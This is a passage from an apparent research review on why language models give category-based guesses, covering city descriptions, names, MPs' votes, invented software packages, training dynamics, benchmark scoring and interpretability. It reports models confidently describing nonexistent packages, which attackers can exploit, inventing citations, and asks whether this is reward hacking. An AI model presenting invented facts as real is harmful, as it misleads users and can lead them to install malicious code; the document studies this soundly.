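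Studies of city descriptions measure what models write about but not whether it is true. In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) had a model write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities and paid people to mark their themes. Eight of the ten cities whose descriptions mentioned culture most often were in the West, while nine of the ten whose descriptions mentioned it least often were in Africa or Asia. Seven of the ten cities whose descriptions mentioned the economy most often were also in Africa or Asia.

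A description of Lagos as a commercial centre can be true, and the model may well have learned it from text about Lagos. The results suggest that a city's region influences which facts a model selects. Selecting facts this way is a milder problem than guessing them, but it still gives readers a stereotyped picture of the city.

Models' descriptions of places are also more alike than people's, even when the models are shown photographs. *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* (2026) compares what models and people wrote about 1,000 photographs of places in the UK. On a measure of how far descriptions differ in meaning from the average one, people scored 0.73 and the models scored between 0.39 and 0.42. Similar descriptions can all be accurate, so this is not evidence of error either.

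Two papers draw different conclusions from a 2024 study by Jang and colleagues, in which ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E 2 portrayed 64 cities. Gao and colleagues cite it as evidence that models' descriptions of places are often generic or stereotyped, especially outside iconic cities. *Can Cities Have Personalities?* (2026) cites it as evidence that models can express recognisable urban identities. Both readings could be right, because a stereotyped portrayal of Paris is still easy to recognise as Paris.

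### People

The clearest example of a category-based guess comes from summaries of articles about people, because the researchers changed only the people's names. Ladhak and colleagues built this test in 2023, using names associated with other countries. Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues ran it on two older and fairly small models in *AdvSumm* (2025). One of them, BART, described a footballer as Indian when his name was Ram Gupta and as Vietnamese when it was Minh Nguyen.

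BART gave a nationality that contradicted the article in 5.6% of its summaries. The rate was 13.4% for Asian nationalities and 0.8% for American ones. The other model, Flan-T5, contradicted the article in only 0.8% of all its summaries, so the rate varies greatly between models, and neither figure is a good estimate for current ones. But the test does show that a name cue can override a nationality stated in the article.

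Newer models can infer a lot from a name. In *NameBERT* (Ming, Shi and Hu, 2026), GPT-5 picked a researcher's country from 99 options, given only the full name, and was right 58.6% of the time. When the countries were merged into 12 broad groups, it was right 79.1% of the time. The correct answer was the country of the researcher's institution, so some errors may involve people who work abroad.

Ming and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on the 1,041 SimpleQA questions whose answer is a person's name. It got 33.6% of them right. To see whether it replaced names it could not recall with names of a different origin, such as an English name for a Japanese one, the researchers sorted the wrong names by origin using their own classifier. The mix of origins was much the same as among the correct answers.

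We would expect this if GPT-4o guesses a name that suits the question, such as a Japanese name for the winner of a Japanese prize. But the totals would also match if it gave English names for ten questions with Japanese answers and Japanese names for ten questions with English answers. Only a question-by-question comparison could rule that out. Even a wrong name of the right origin may not be a guess from the category, because the model might have recalled another winner of the same prize. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer about 60% of these questions, so not all models name someone as readily as GPT-4o does.

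Politicians make a useful test because their party and their votes are both on record. A member who votes with the party is easy to predict from the party alone, so a model that knows about individuals should be more accurate than one that doesn't when members vote against their party.

In *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction*, Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026) asked models to place 225 members of the Swiss National Council on a scale from 0 (right) to 10 (left). They compared the answers with scores calculated from the members' votes. GPT-5 received each member's name, party and party bloc, with an instruction not to rely only on the party label. Its answers were off by 0.75 points on average, while using the party's true average for every member would have given an average error of only 0.30.

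That comparison puts GPT-5 at a disadvantage, because the party averages come from the same votes it had to predict. Some of its error may come from misplacing whole parties. Still, even with whatever it knew about individual members, GPT-5 was less accurate than it would have been using only accurate knowledge of the parties.

The errors for two parties show different ways a category can mislead. Even with extra background on each member, GPT-5 placed the Greens further left than they had voted. The party has a reputation for being left of the Social Democrats, but in this period its members had often moved towards the centre to build alliances, so the prior was wrong for the category as a whole. Among the Social Democrats, the errors varied most from member to member. GPT-5 scored one member at 6.5, but that member's votes put them at 9.0. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model handles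 differences within this party less well than within others.

Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, used models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families to predict how 710 members voted on 47 proposals in 2024, based on speeches from the debates and a description of each member. The best model scored 0.793 on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.666 for always predicting the majority vote.

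To find out which details mattered, the researchers varied the description they gave the smaller Llama model. With only a member's name, it scored 0.681, barely better than always predicting the majority. Adding the national party raised the score to 0.722, and adding everything else, including age, birthplace and country, raised it only to 0.728. The model therefore predicted votes mostly from the party, although it did know something about some of the members. Given only the names, it mentioned the correct European party group at least once for 150 of 653 members.

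However, simulated members of the same national party disagreed almost as much as real ones, with a median variance in their votes of 0.11 in the simulation and 0.13 in reality. As with the names in SimpleQA, the overall pattern can be realistic even when the individual predictions are wrong. The model usually predicted the positions of the centre-left and progressive groups correctly, and Kreutner and colleagues infer that most of its mistakes on these groups concerned members who voted against their group.

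The task in both studies was prediction, so an estimate based on the party was a reasonable reply. The same estimate would be misleading if it were stated as fact to someone who asked how a member had actually voted.

Models also make category-based guesses about the person asking. When Chen and colleagues gave every invented customer the same list of restaurants and the same budget, the restaurants that the models recommended to the highest earners still cost $13.30 more per transaction than those recommended to the lowest earners. The models had only group characteristics to distinguish the customers, so the pricier recommendations were a guess about what a rich person would like.

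### Products

Programmers build software partly from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they install by name from a public registry. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, asked 17 models to use packages and other components that do not exist but have plausible names. The right response was to say that the component did not exist. All the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the results may not hold for the leading commercial models.

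One request was for code that loads settings from a file using dotenv-vault-lite, a fictional JavaScript package. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, replied with an install command, usage examples, a set of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the package as real. The table shows how often models made this mistake with fictional components.

| Fictional component | All 17 models (%) | The five largest (%) |
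|---|---|---|
| JavaScript packages (npm) | 94 | 87 |
| Rust packages | 87 | 84 |
| C header files | 76 | 68 |
| Go modules | 63 | 50 |
| Python packages (PyPI) | 63 | 50 |
| Java components | 33 | 15 |

These rates come from only 12 fictional JavaScript packages and ten Rust ones, so a different selection could give different figures. When a request misspelled the name of a real package, models accepted the error only 14% of the time. They are much better at detecting misspelled names than unfamiliar ones.

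Model size helped little. Two models from the same OpenAI family treated plausible fictional components as real 80% and 79% of the time, although one had about six times as many parameters as the other. The main exception was MiniMax-M3, which treated half of the fictional JavaScript and Rust packages as real.

Across the whole benchmark, which also includes requests for impossible algorithms, 66% of hallucinations gave the reader no warning. In another 19%, the model said that something might not exist or might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. These shares are approximate, because the language model that sorted the answers agreed with human judges on this point only 67% of the time.

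The invented details sometimes look like category-based guesses. DeepSeek gave the fictional package dotenv-vault-lite options called "path", "encoding" and "debug", which are also options in dotenv, a real package that does the same job. A programmer who knew only what such packages usually offer might have guessed the same names. Other details are harder to explain this way. MiniMax-M3 described another fictional package, @secure-io/sanitize, as a Microsoft product, although the request didn't mention Microsoft. The benchmark scores whether a model treats the component as real, not how typical the details are, so it doesn't show how common each kind of invention is.

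These inventions can do more harm than a wrong fact about a town. An attacker can register a name that models tend to invent and upload malicious code under it. A programmer who follows the model's instructions will then install that code.

The software results are weak evidence about products in general. A model asked for the voltage of an obscure cordless drill might give 18 volts because many drills use it, and a model asked about an unfamiliar blood-pressure drug might list the usual side effects for its class. The software results make both guesses plausible but don't show how often either happens. They also concern packages that do not exist, so every detail about them is false, whereas a guess about a real drill or drug will often be right. A direct test would use real products with an unusual specification or side effect and count how often models give the usual one.

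### Obscure entities and unusual ones

In all three domains, models tend to give a specific answer even when they have little or no information about the individual, but the kinds of entity they get wrong differ. With places, they make more errors about obscure ones. Llama recalled the populations of large counties best, and unmatched restaurants were more common where there were fewer visits and reviews. Fictional packages are the extreme case, since there is nothing to know about them. Members of parliament, by contrast, leave a long public record, but they are hard to predict when they differ from their party.

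The remedies differ for the same reason. A list of real venues almost eliminated the invented restaurants, and checking a registry would show whether a package exists. Neither check would have helped BART, which wrote the nationality that the person's name suggested even though the article gave the correct one.

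## Why does training teach the category before the individual?

A language model learns by predicting each next token of its training text while an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the right token more probable. A sentence about where someone was born can teach the model both which birthplaces are common and where that person was born. Every sentence about a birthplace helps with the first, but only the few sentences about that person help with the second.

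In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed both kinds of learning in a model they trained on invented biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and place of residence. To write a biography, the researchers picked a template for each attribute, such as "[name] is a native of [place]", filled in the details and shuffled the six sentences. They chose the details at random, so a name gave no clue to the person's attributes. The model had 44 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They tested it with templates it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

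The model learned in three phases:

1. In a very short first phase, it learned how common each value is, for example what share of people were born in Shanghai.
2. Its performance then stopped improving. On this plateau, it predicted about as well as an ideal model could without knowing anything about any individual.
3. Finally, it began to connect names with attributes, and its predictions about individuals gradually improved.

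On the plateau, all of the model's answers are category-based guesses that use the broadest possible category, everyone in the data. Cao and colleagues had found something similar in BERT, whose answers changed only slightly with the subject. The three phases also appeared when Zucchet and colleagues changed the learning rate, the model size, the number of people or the type of network.

### How well can a model do without knowing anyone?

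To recognise the plateau, the researchers had to work out how well a model could predict if it knew only how common each value is. They measured predictions by their *loss*, which is low when the model gives the right value a high probability. In bits, the loss is −log₂ of that probability, so a probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1/8 costs three. Without knowledge of individuals, the lowest possible average loss is the entropy of the values:

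H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of people who have the value v. Zucchet and colleagues call this the *no-knowledge baseline*.

Suppose there are only four birthplaces, with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A model that gives everyone these same four probabilities has an average loss of (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 bits. Using any other single set of probabilities for everyone gives a higher loss. Giving each place 1/4 results in a loss of 2 bits. Giving the most common place 97% and the others 1% each results in a loss of 3.34 bits, because the correct birthplace gets only 1% for half the people. To get below 1.75 bits, a model has to give different people different probabilities and favour the right places, which requires information about individuals.

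Accuracy would not show this, because a model that names the most common place for everyone is right half the time whether it gives that place a probability of 50% or 97%.

The baseline is harder to apply to real people, because their names do carry clues. If most people with French names were born in one of the four places, a model could get below 1.75 bits from names alone. A fair baseline would be the entropy within the narrowest category that the name suggests, but researchers do not know exactly which categories a model uses.

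### Why the plateau grows with the number of people

The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of individuals. Zucchet and colleagues explain this statistically. A single biography that gives James Frida Zhu's birthplace as Shanghai doesn't show that the birthplace is tied to Zhu in particular. The model has to train on several biographies of Zhu before it can learn that the place is always the same. In a population twice as large, each person comes up half as often, so learning this takes about twice as long.

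Another reason is how the model uses *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. In the first phase, when the model predicted a birthplace, it put little attention on the name and more on words like "is a native of", which show what type of answer should follow. As long as the name contributes little, a wrong prediction does little to change how the model processes that name. During the plateau, attention to names rose steadily even though the predictions did not improve.

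The researchers tested this by saving one model's attention patterns at different points in training and imposing them on a second model while training it from scratch. The second model had no plateau when given patterns from after the first model's plateau. It learned more slowly with patterns from early in training than with an untrained model's patterns. First learning what is typical therefore seems to delay learning about individuals, because it draws attention away from the names.

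The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. The model learned sooner to use names, and this skill carried over to everyone else, but the model then learned more slowly about the people who appeared rarely. Training on a small group first and then on everyone worked better than any fixed mixture tested.

Varied wording matters too. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, trained two somewhat larger models on biographies of 120,000 invented people. With one biography per person, the smaller of the two predicted the first token of an attribute correctly in 95.8% of the sentences it had trained on, but in only 15.4% of new sentences about the same people. With five biographies per person, it got 94.7% of the new sentences right. Wang and colleagues explain that a phrase which appears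 with many different answers does little to predict any one of them, so the model learns to rely on the name instead. A model has little chance to learn this way about a town that appears on a single web page.

Results from other experiments fit this order. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports that models first narrow their choice to words that could be answers and only later learn which answer belongs to which subject. Real training text is less tidy than invented biographies, though. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears strongly predicts whether a model recalls it. But in *LMEnt* (2025), a model learned and forgot facts throughout training, and frequency alone did not determine which ones. So a large model probably doesn't move from categories to individuals at a single moment, and it can know a capital city well while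 it has still learned nothing about Tornavik.

### Confident answers about strangers

For a person who does not appear in the training text, the best prediction is still the overall distribution of values. The model roughly predicted this distribution during the plateau, but stopped once it started to learn about individuals. Zucchet and colleagues found that it then gave high probabilities to wrong values for people it had never seen, which raised its loss on these people above the no-knowledge baseline. On average, it was still less confident about them than about people in its training data.

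Zucchet and colleagues suggest that such errors may be a counterpart of accurate recall. Their experiment does not establish why, but Wang and colleagues' theory suggests a possible reason. In their simplified one-layer model, each part of a name adds to or subtracts from the score of each possible answer. If several people called John studied mathematics, "John" will raise the score of "Math" for the next John. This association is pure noise in the invented biographies, though it is often a useful cue in real text.

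The model's later mistakes can therefore differ from its guesses on the plateau, which follow the category prior and have suitably low confidence. Later in training, the model can be far more confident in a wrong answer than the prior justifies, and that answer may not be the typical value. The experiment is good evidence that models learn the distribution of values first, but it does not show that every later wrong answer is a category-based guess.

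### When common facts displace rare ones

A model can also give the typical answer when its training text contained the right one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, call this *knowledge overshadowing*, meaning that frequent knowledge displaces rarer knowledge that shares some of its wording. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote the paper *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, it named Kaplan, who wrote a much better-known paper on scaling laws.

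They measured overshadowing with pairs of facts that share most of their words but have different answers. They took the rate at which a model gives the frequent answer to the rarer question, where it is wrong, and divided it by the rate at which it gives that answer to the frequent question, where it is right. The result, *R*, is 0 if the model never confuses the two and 1 if it gives the frequent answer equally often to both. Three variables affected *R*:

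- *Popularity* (P) is the number of training examples of the frequent kind for each example of the rarer kind. If 100 sentences describe towns without a station and ten describe Tornavik's station, P is 10.
- *Length* (L) is the length of the whole question divided by the length of the part that sets the rarer fact apart. If a question has 12 tokens and "Tornavik" takes up three of them, L is 4.
- *Size* (S) is the number of parameters in the model.

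*R* rose linearly with the logarithm of each variable when the other two were held constant. For popularity, R = α log(P/P₀), where α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data, so going from 5:1 to 10:1 adds as much to *R* as going from 50:1 to 100:1. This increase can't continue indefinitely, because *R* has little room to grow once the model gives both questions the same answer.

To find these relations, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on made-up strings of tokens, with popularity and length ratios of up to 100:1. They then used the fitted lines to predict the error rates of existing models, with up to 13 billion parameters, that had been trained further on invented facts about things like times and places. The predictions had an average relative error of 8.0% (for example, predicting 54% when the true rate is 50%).

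Larger models did worse, even though the largest models that Calderon and colleagues tested had stored the most facts. These results are compatible because *R* measures confusion between competing facts, not how many facts a model has stored. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at compressing what they learn into general patterns, which they then apply to the exceptions too. However, the finding that larger models did worse comes from artificial data, and I would not be confident in extending it to current commercial models on this evidence alone.

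Zhang and colleagues also compared the open model OLMo with its public training text, and again found that frequent knowledge tended to displace rarer knowledge. They acknowledge that they cannot measure popularity precisely in ordinary text, where the same fact can be worded in many ways. They propose detecting overshadowing by hiding words in the question and comparing the model's predictions.

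### Errors on facts that follow no pattern

Knowing the category helps a model guess whether a town has a station, but not when someone's birthday is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models will make errors on facts like birthdays after *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, even if all the training text is true.

Kalai and colleagues start from the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. Any language model can do this if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random errors, and prove that a model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its rate of misjudging statements in this test. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, no model can tell the true date from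 the 364 false ones, so it will misjudge many such statements and generate false ones.

The number of errors depends on how many facts appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the people in a large sample appear only once, about a fifth of further draws will probably be people who weren't in the sample. With 100 million training examples, the exact bound for birthdays is about two percentage points lower, and lower still if the model is poorly calibrated.

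The proof requires the model to be calibrated because a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. Such a model would be very bad at predicting its training text, where a mention of someone's birthday usually includes the date. Pretraining pushes a model towards probabilities that match the text, and a model with such probabilities will sometimes produce false dates.

This bound assumes that all answers are equally likely, so it does not apply directly to category-based guesses. A model with no information about a person guesses the wrong birthday 364 times in 365, but a model with no information about a town is wrong only 20 times in 100 if it answers "no station". The model has equally little information in both cases, but the strong category prior makes most of its answers about towns correct, so the missing information is harder to detect.

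The bound also doesn't explain every error. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that models often invent references to publications, although most publications appear many times in training text. They suspect that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database does. They also report that later experiments largely support the predicted relation between errors, facts that appear once, and calibration.

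### Why grading rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers train models further to answer questions helpfully, and this could teach them to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives only a little. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so a method that makes a model guess less can appear to make the model worse.

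The table shows the average score for three responses. A right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none. The first guess is that a small coastal town has no station, which is right 80% of the time. The second guess is a random birthday.

| Response | No penalty for errors | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No station" (80% likely) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
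| A random birthday (1 in 365) | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary right-or-wrong grading has no penalty for wrong answers, so even a random birthday has a higher expected score than "I don't know". In general, guessing raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above *t*, where the penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t). With a penalty of 3, that chance must be above 75%, and with a penalty of 9, it must be above 90%.

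Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. Even a light penalty would discourage the birthday guess, but a good category-based guess would still raise the expected score under all but the harshest penalties. The scheme also scores a guess the same as a recalled fact with the same chance of being right, and gives no extra credit for labelling a guess as a guess. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out replies like "I would guess...".

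Results from two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA illustrate the problem. The older o4-mini answered nearly everything, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. Accuracy alone therefore ranks o4-mini higher, even though it made almost four times as many errors. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's earlier, lower score came from declining to guess.

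In February 2026 they tried a simple remedy on four leading models from 2025. Each model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four but also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the questions included the scoring rule, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty tested. But it would do little against category-based guesses, because a model that answers "no station" both times would not abstain.

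### Is grading really to blame?

Kalai and colleagues argue that false answers are inevitable only in pretrained models that match their training text, not in all language models, as some researchers have claimed. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, since a model that finds nothing still scores better by guessing than by saying it doesn't know.

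A harder problem is that a model may be unable to tell which of its answers are guesses. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. They gave it a realistic ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, with a 71% chance that a random right answer received higher confidence than a random wrong one. To cut its errors to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. On this view, developers prefer models that guess partly because users lose so much useful information when a model abstains, and new scoring rules would not prevent that loss.

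Yona and colleagues recommend that models hedge uncertain answers appropriately instead of withholding them. They respond to the objection that users prefer confident answers by saying that a model can hedge only the doubtful detail, such as a single date. But the hedge they want reflects how likely the model is to repeat its answer, and a model with a strong category prior can make the same guess every time.

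It is also hard to show that rewards cause guessing in real models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared open models before and after the later stages of training, using 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the further-trained models than in the pretrained ones.

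Both results fit the incentive account, but Naboulsi had predicted before collecting data that the increase would be largest where the incentive to invent a citation was strongest, and it was not. The models may just have learned to follow instructions, including requests for citations they could not supply. Naboulsi concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could settle the question.

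*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment, though not about citations, in which researchers rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during training. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. This is good evidence that rewards can change how often a model guesses, but it does not show how much of the guessing in commercial models comes from the benchmarks their developers use.

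## What happens inside a model that lacks the fact?

When a model is asked about a fact it never learned, it still runs every layer and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Researchers can record what each layer contributes, block part of that contribution and see how the answer changes. They first studied correct answers, which led to a standard account of how models recall facts. Later experiments looked for what differs when a model guesses. Most of these experiments used fairly small models that anyone can download, because researchers need access to a model's internal numbers.

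### The standard account of recall

A model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates in each layer. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. The model predicts the next word from the representation of the prompt's last token, so information about the entity has to reach that position.

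Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this process in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They used unfinished sentences that the models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word is "Apple". They found three steps:

1. In the early layers, MLPs add information about the subject to the representation of its last token. In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 words that this representation favoured most came from Wikipedia passages about the subject.
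2. Information about the relation, here "is owned by", moves to the last position.
3. In the upper layers, attention uses the relation to pick out the right attribute from the subject's representation and bring it to the last position.

To find out when information moves, researchers stopped the last position from attending to certain words in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35–45%. Attention also contributes substantially to selecting the answer, which ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation before attention moved it to the top.

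Even for a famous subject, the enriched representation can contain more than facts about that subject. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's favoured words included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", which seem to come from his region rather than from facts about him.

### Adding up scores

A model gives every candidate word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Each score is a sum of contributions from many parts of the model. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, used this sum to work out what each part adds in the model Pythia-2.8b. They looked mainly at attention heads, the units within a layer that each carry out attention separately.

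*Subject heads* raise the scores of the subject's attributes, whatever the question. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raised the score of "basketball". *Relation heads* raise the scores of many possible answers to the question, largely regardless of the subject. When the sentence asks for a capital, they raise the scores of many cities, and each city's increase is about the same for every country. Some heads do both. MLPs at the last position also raise the scores of many possible answers without favouring the right one. The right answer scores highest because only it gets a large contribution from both the subject and the relation.

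The score of a value *v* is s(v) = s_relation(v) + s_subject(v), and its probability is e^s(v) divided by the sum of e^s over all candidates. Suppose the sentence is "[name] plays the sport of" and there are only five candidates. With made-up numbers, the relation gives football 3 points, basketball and tennis 2 each, cricket 1 and "NBA" 0. The table shows the total scores and probabilities for three names.

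| Candidate | Michael Jordan | An unknown player | An unknown player with an Indian name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 3 (4%) | 3 (52%) | 3 (22%) |
| Basketball | 6 (83%) | 2 (19%) | 2 (8%) |
| Tennis | 2 (2%) | 2 (19%) | 2 (8%) |
| Cricket | 1 (1%) | 1 (7%) | 4 (60%) |
| NBA | 4 (11%) | 0 (3%) | 0 (1%) |

Jordan's name adds 4 points each to "basketball" and "NBA". The relation alone favours football and the name alone leaves "basketball" and "NBA" tied, but together they favour basketball. An unknown name adds nothing, which leaves only the relation's scores, a prior that is the same for every athlete. In the last column, the name adds 3 points to cricket because it looks Indian. The model has learned nothing about this player either, but it gives a fairly confident answer that depends on the name.

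The last two columns go beyond what Chughtai and colleagues tested. They used a small set of handwritten prompts and kept only those where the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring outputs. They also report early signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. But if the contributions do add up in this way, a model needs no special process for guessing. It uses the same process as for Jordan, with a smaller or less specific contribution from the name.

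### Separating recall from guesswork

A correct answer can be a guess, so experiments that use only correct answers may mix guesses with recalled facts. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* examined the 1,209 facts from CounterFact, a widely used test set, that GPT-2 completes correctly. It found that 510 of these completions probably rest on heuristics, or shortcuts such as inferring a country from a name. The likely cue was the wording of the question for 335, a person's name for 155, and both for 20. Only 478 looked like exact recall. The labels show only that a shortcut would have led to the answer, and the model may not have used it.

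To study guesses separately, the researchers developed PRISM, a method for building test sets for a particular model. It sorts predictions by three criteria:

1. The model must be completing a fact, so its prediction must be of the right type, such as a place name for a birthplace.
2. The prediction must be confident, which means that it appears among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the question.
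3. The prediction must not depend on heuristics. The researchers checked for names that give the answer away, as Poerner and colleagues had, and for answers that the model also gives when "he", "she" or "it" replaces the name. They also used Wikipedia page views to estimate whether the model had memorised the fact.

Together, the criteria give four scenarios, shown here with examples from GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2.

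| Scenario | Completes a fact | Confident | Free of heuristics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | No | – | – | "Benjamin later joined a number of" → "other" |
| Guesswork | Yes | No | – | "Joseph Clay was originally from" → "Ohio" |
| Heuristics recall | Yes | Yes | No | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → "Japan" |
| Exact fact recall | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

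Joseph Clay came from Philadelphia. The name Hirashima Hideyoshi was invented, like all the names in the heuristics examples, so that the model could not have memorised anything about them. The answers "Ohio" for Joseph Clay and "Japan" for Hirashima Hideyoshi may both be category-based guesses, but "Japan" stays the same when the question is reworded, as a recalled fact would.

The checks miss some shortcuts. The researchers found no cue for 1,771 confident predictions that GPT-2 XL made about invented entities. Some of these predictions seem to rest on part of a famous name. For example, the model gave "philosophy" as the field of Nina Schopenhauer, an invented person.

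The researchers then used *causal tracing* to see which parts of the model matter in each scenario. They scrambled the subject's representation, which lowers the probability of the model's answer, and then restored the original numbers one place at a time. The more of the lost probability this recovers, the more that place matters for the answer.

For exact recall, the MLPs in the middle layers at the subject's last token mattered most, as the standard account predicts. For guesswork, the late layers at the last position mattered most, as they did for generic text. For heuristics, no single position stood out. When the researchers mixed the three in equal shares, the result looked like recall, although two-thirds of the examples were heuristics or guesswork. The standard account therefore describes recall well, but evidence averaged over correct answers does not show that the model recalled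 each one.

The researchers also repeated the attention-blocking experiment. Blocking attention to the subject cut the probability of the answer by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text. For heuristics it caused no drop, and the answer seemed to come from MLPs at the last position. This is surprising for "Japan", which must depend on the name somehow. One possible reason is that the heuristics set combines guesses from names with guesses from the question's wording, which shouldn't need the name. Information about the name may also have reached the last position through other words, a route that Geva and colleagues say their method can miss.

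A small network could identify the right scenario from the causal-tracing results 72–78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. However, the exact recall examples all involved real subjects with many Wikipedia readers, while the heuristics examples all involved invented ones. The network may therefore have learned partly to distinguish well-known names from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than distinguishing recall from guessing.

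### Recognising a name

Models have internal signals for whether a name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched for these signals in Google's Gemma 2 models with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a representation into many *features*, only a few of which are active at once. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

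Some features were active almost only for known entities, and others almost only for unknown ones. This pattern held across all four entity types. One "unknown" feature was active for "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers.

To test whether these features affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues strengthened them artificially, a technique called *steering*. When they asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the "unknown" feature made it refuse nearly all of them. This could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature could make it invent an answer about a player who doesn't exist. The "unknown" feature also reduced later layers' attention to the name,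 so it acts on the step that would otherwise carry the attribute to the last position.

These features detect whether a name is familiar, but a model can recognise a name without having learned the fact in question. For example, it may recognise a town and know that it lies on an island but still have to guess whether the town has a station. The labels are also imperfect because, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge, a model that guesses two attributes correctly counts as knowing the entity.

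Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". Asked the same question in a chat, it replied that it could find no record of him. In chats, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. Features for a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them and let the model answer. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

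A familiar name can lead a model to guess when it lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several of the "known" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model refused to answer. The wrong answer was a plausible guess for a deep-learning researcher, and the model seems to have given it because it recognised Karpathy's name but didn't know which papers he had written.

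Lindsey and colleagues warn that their features capture only part of the process. Strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and other effects appeared only at unusually high strengths. They estimate that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from these successes.

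### Is there a signal for making things up?

Even if recognising a name switches off a refusal, a separate signal might be active when a model invents an answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, looked for one in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. On 784 questions, the model gave 235 right answers, 402 wrong ones and 147 refusals. All the refusals were on questions about events after the model's training data ended. It never refused questions about older, obscure facts, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars.

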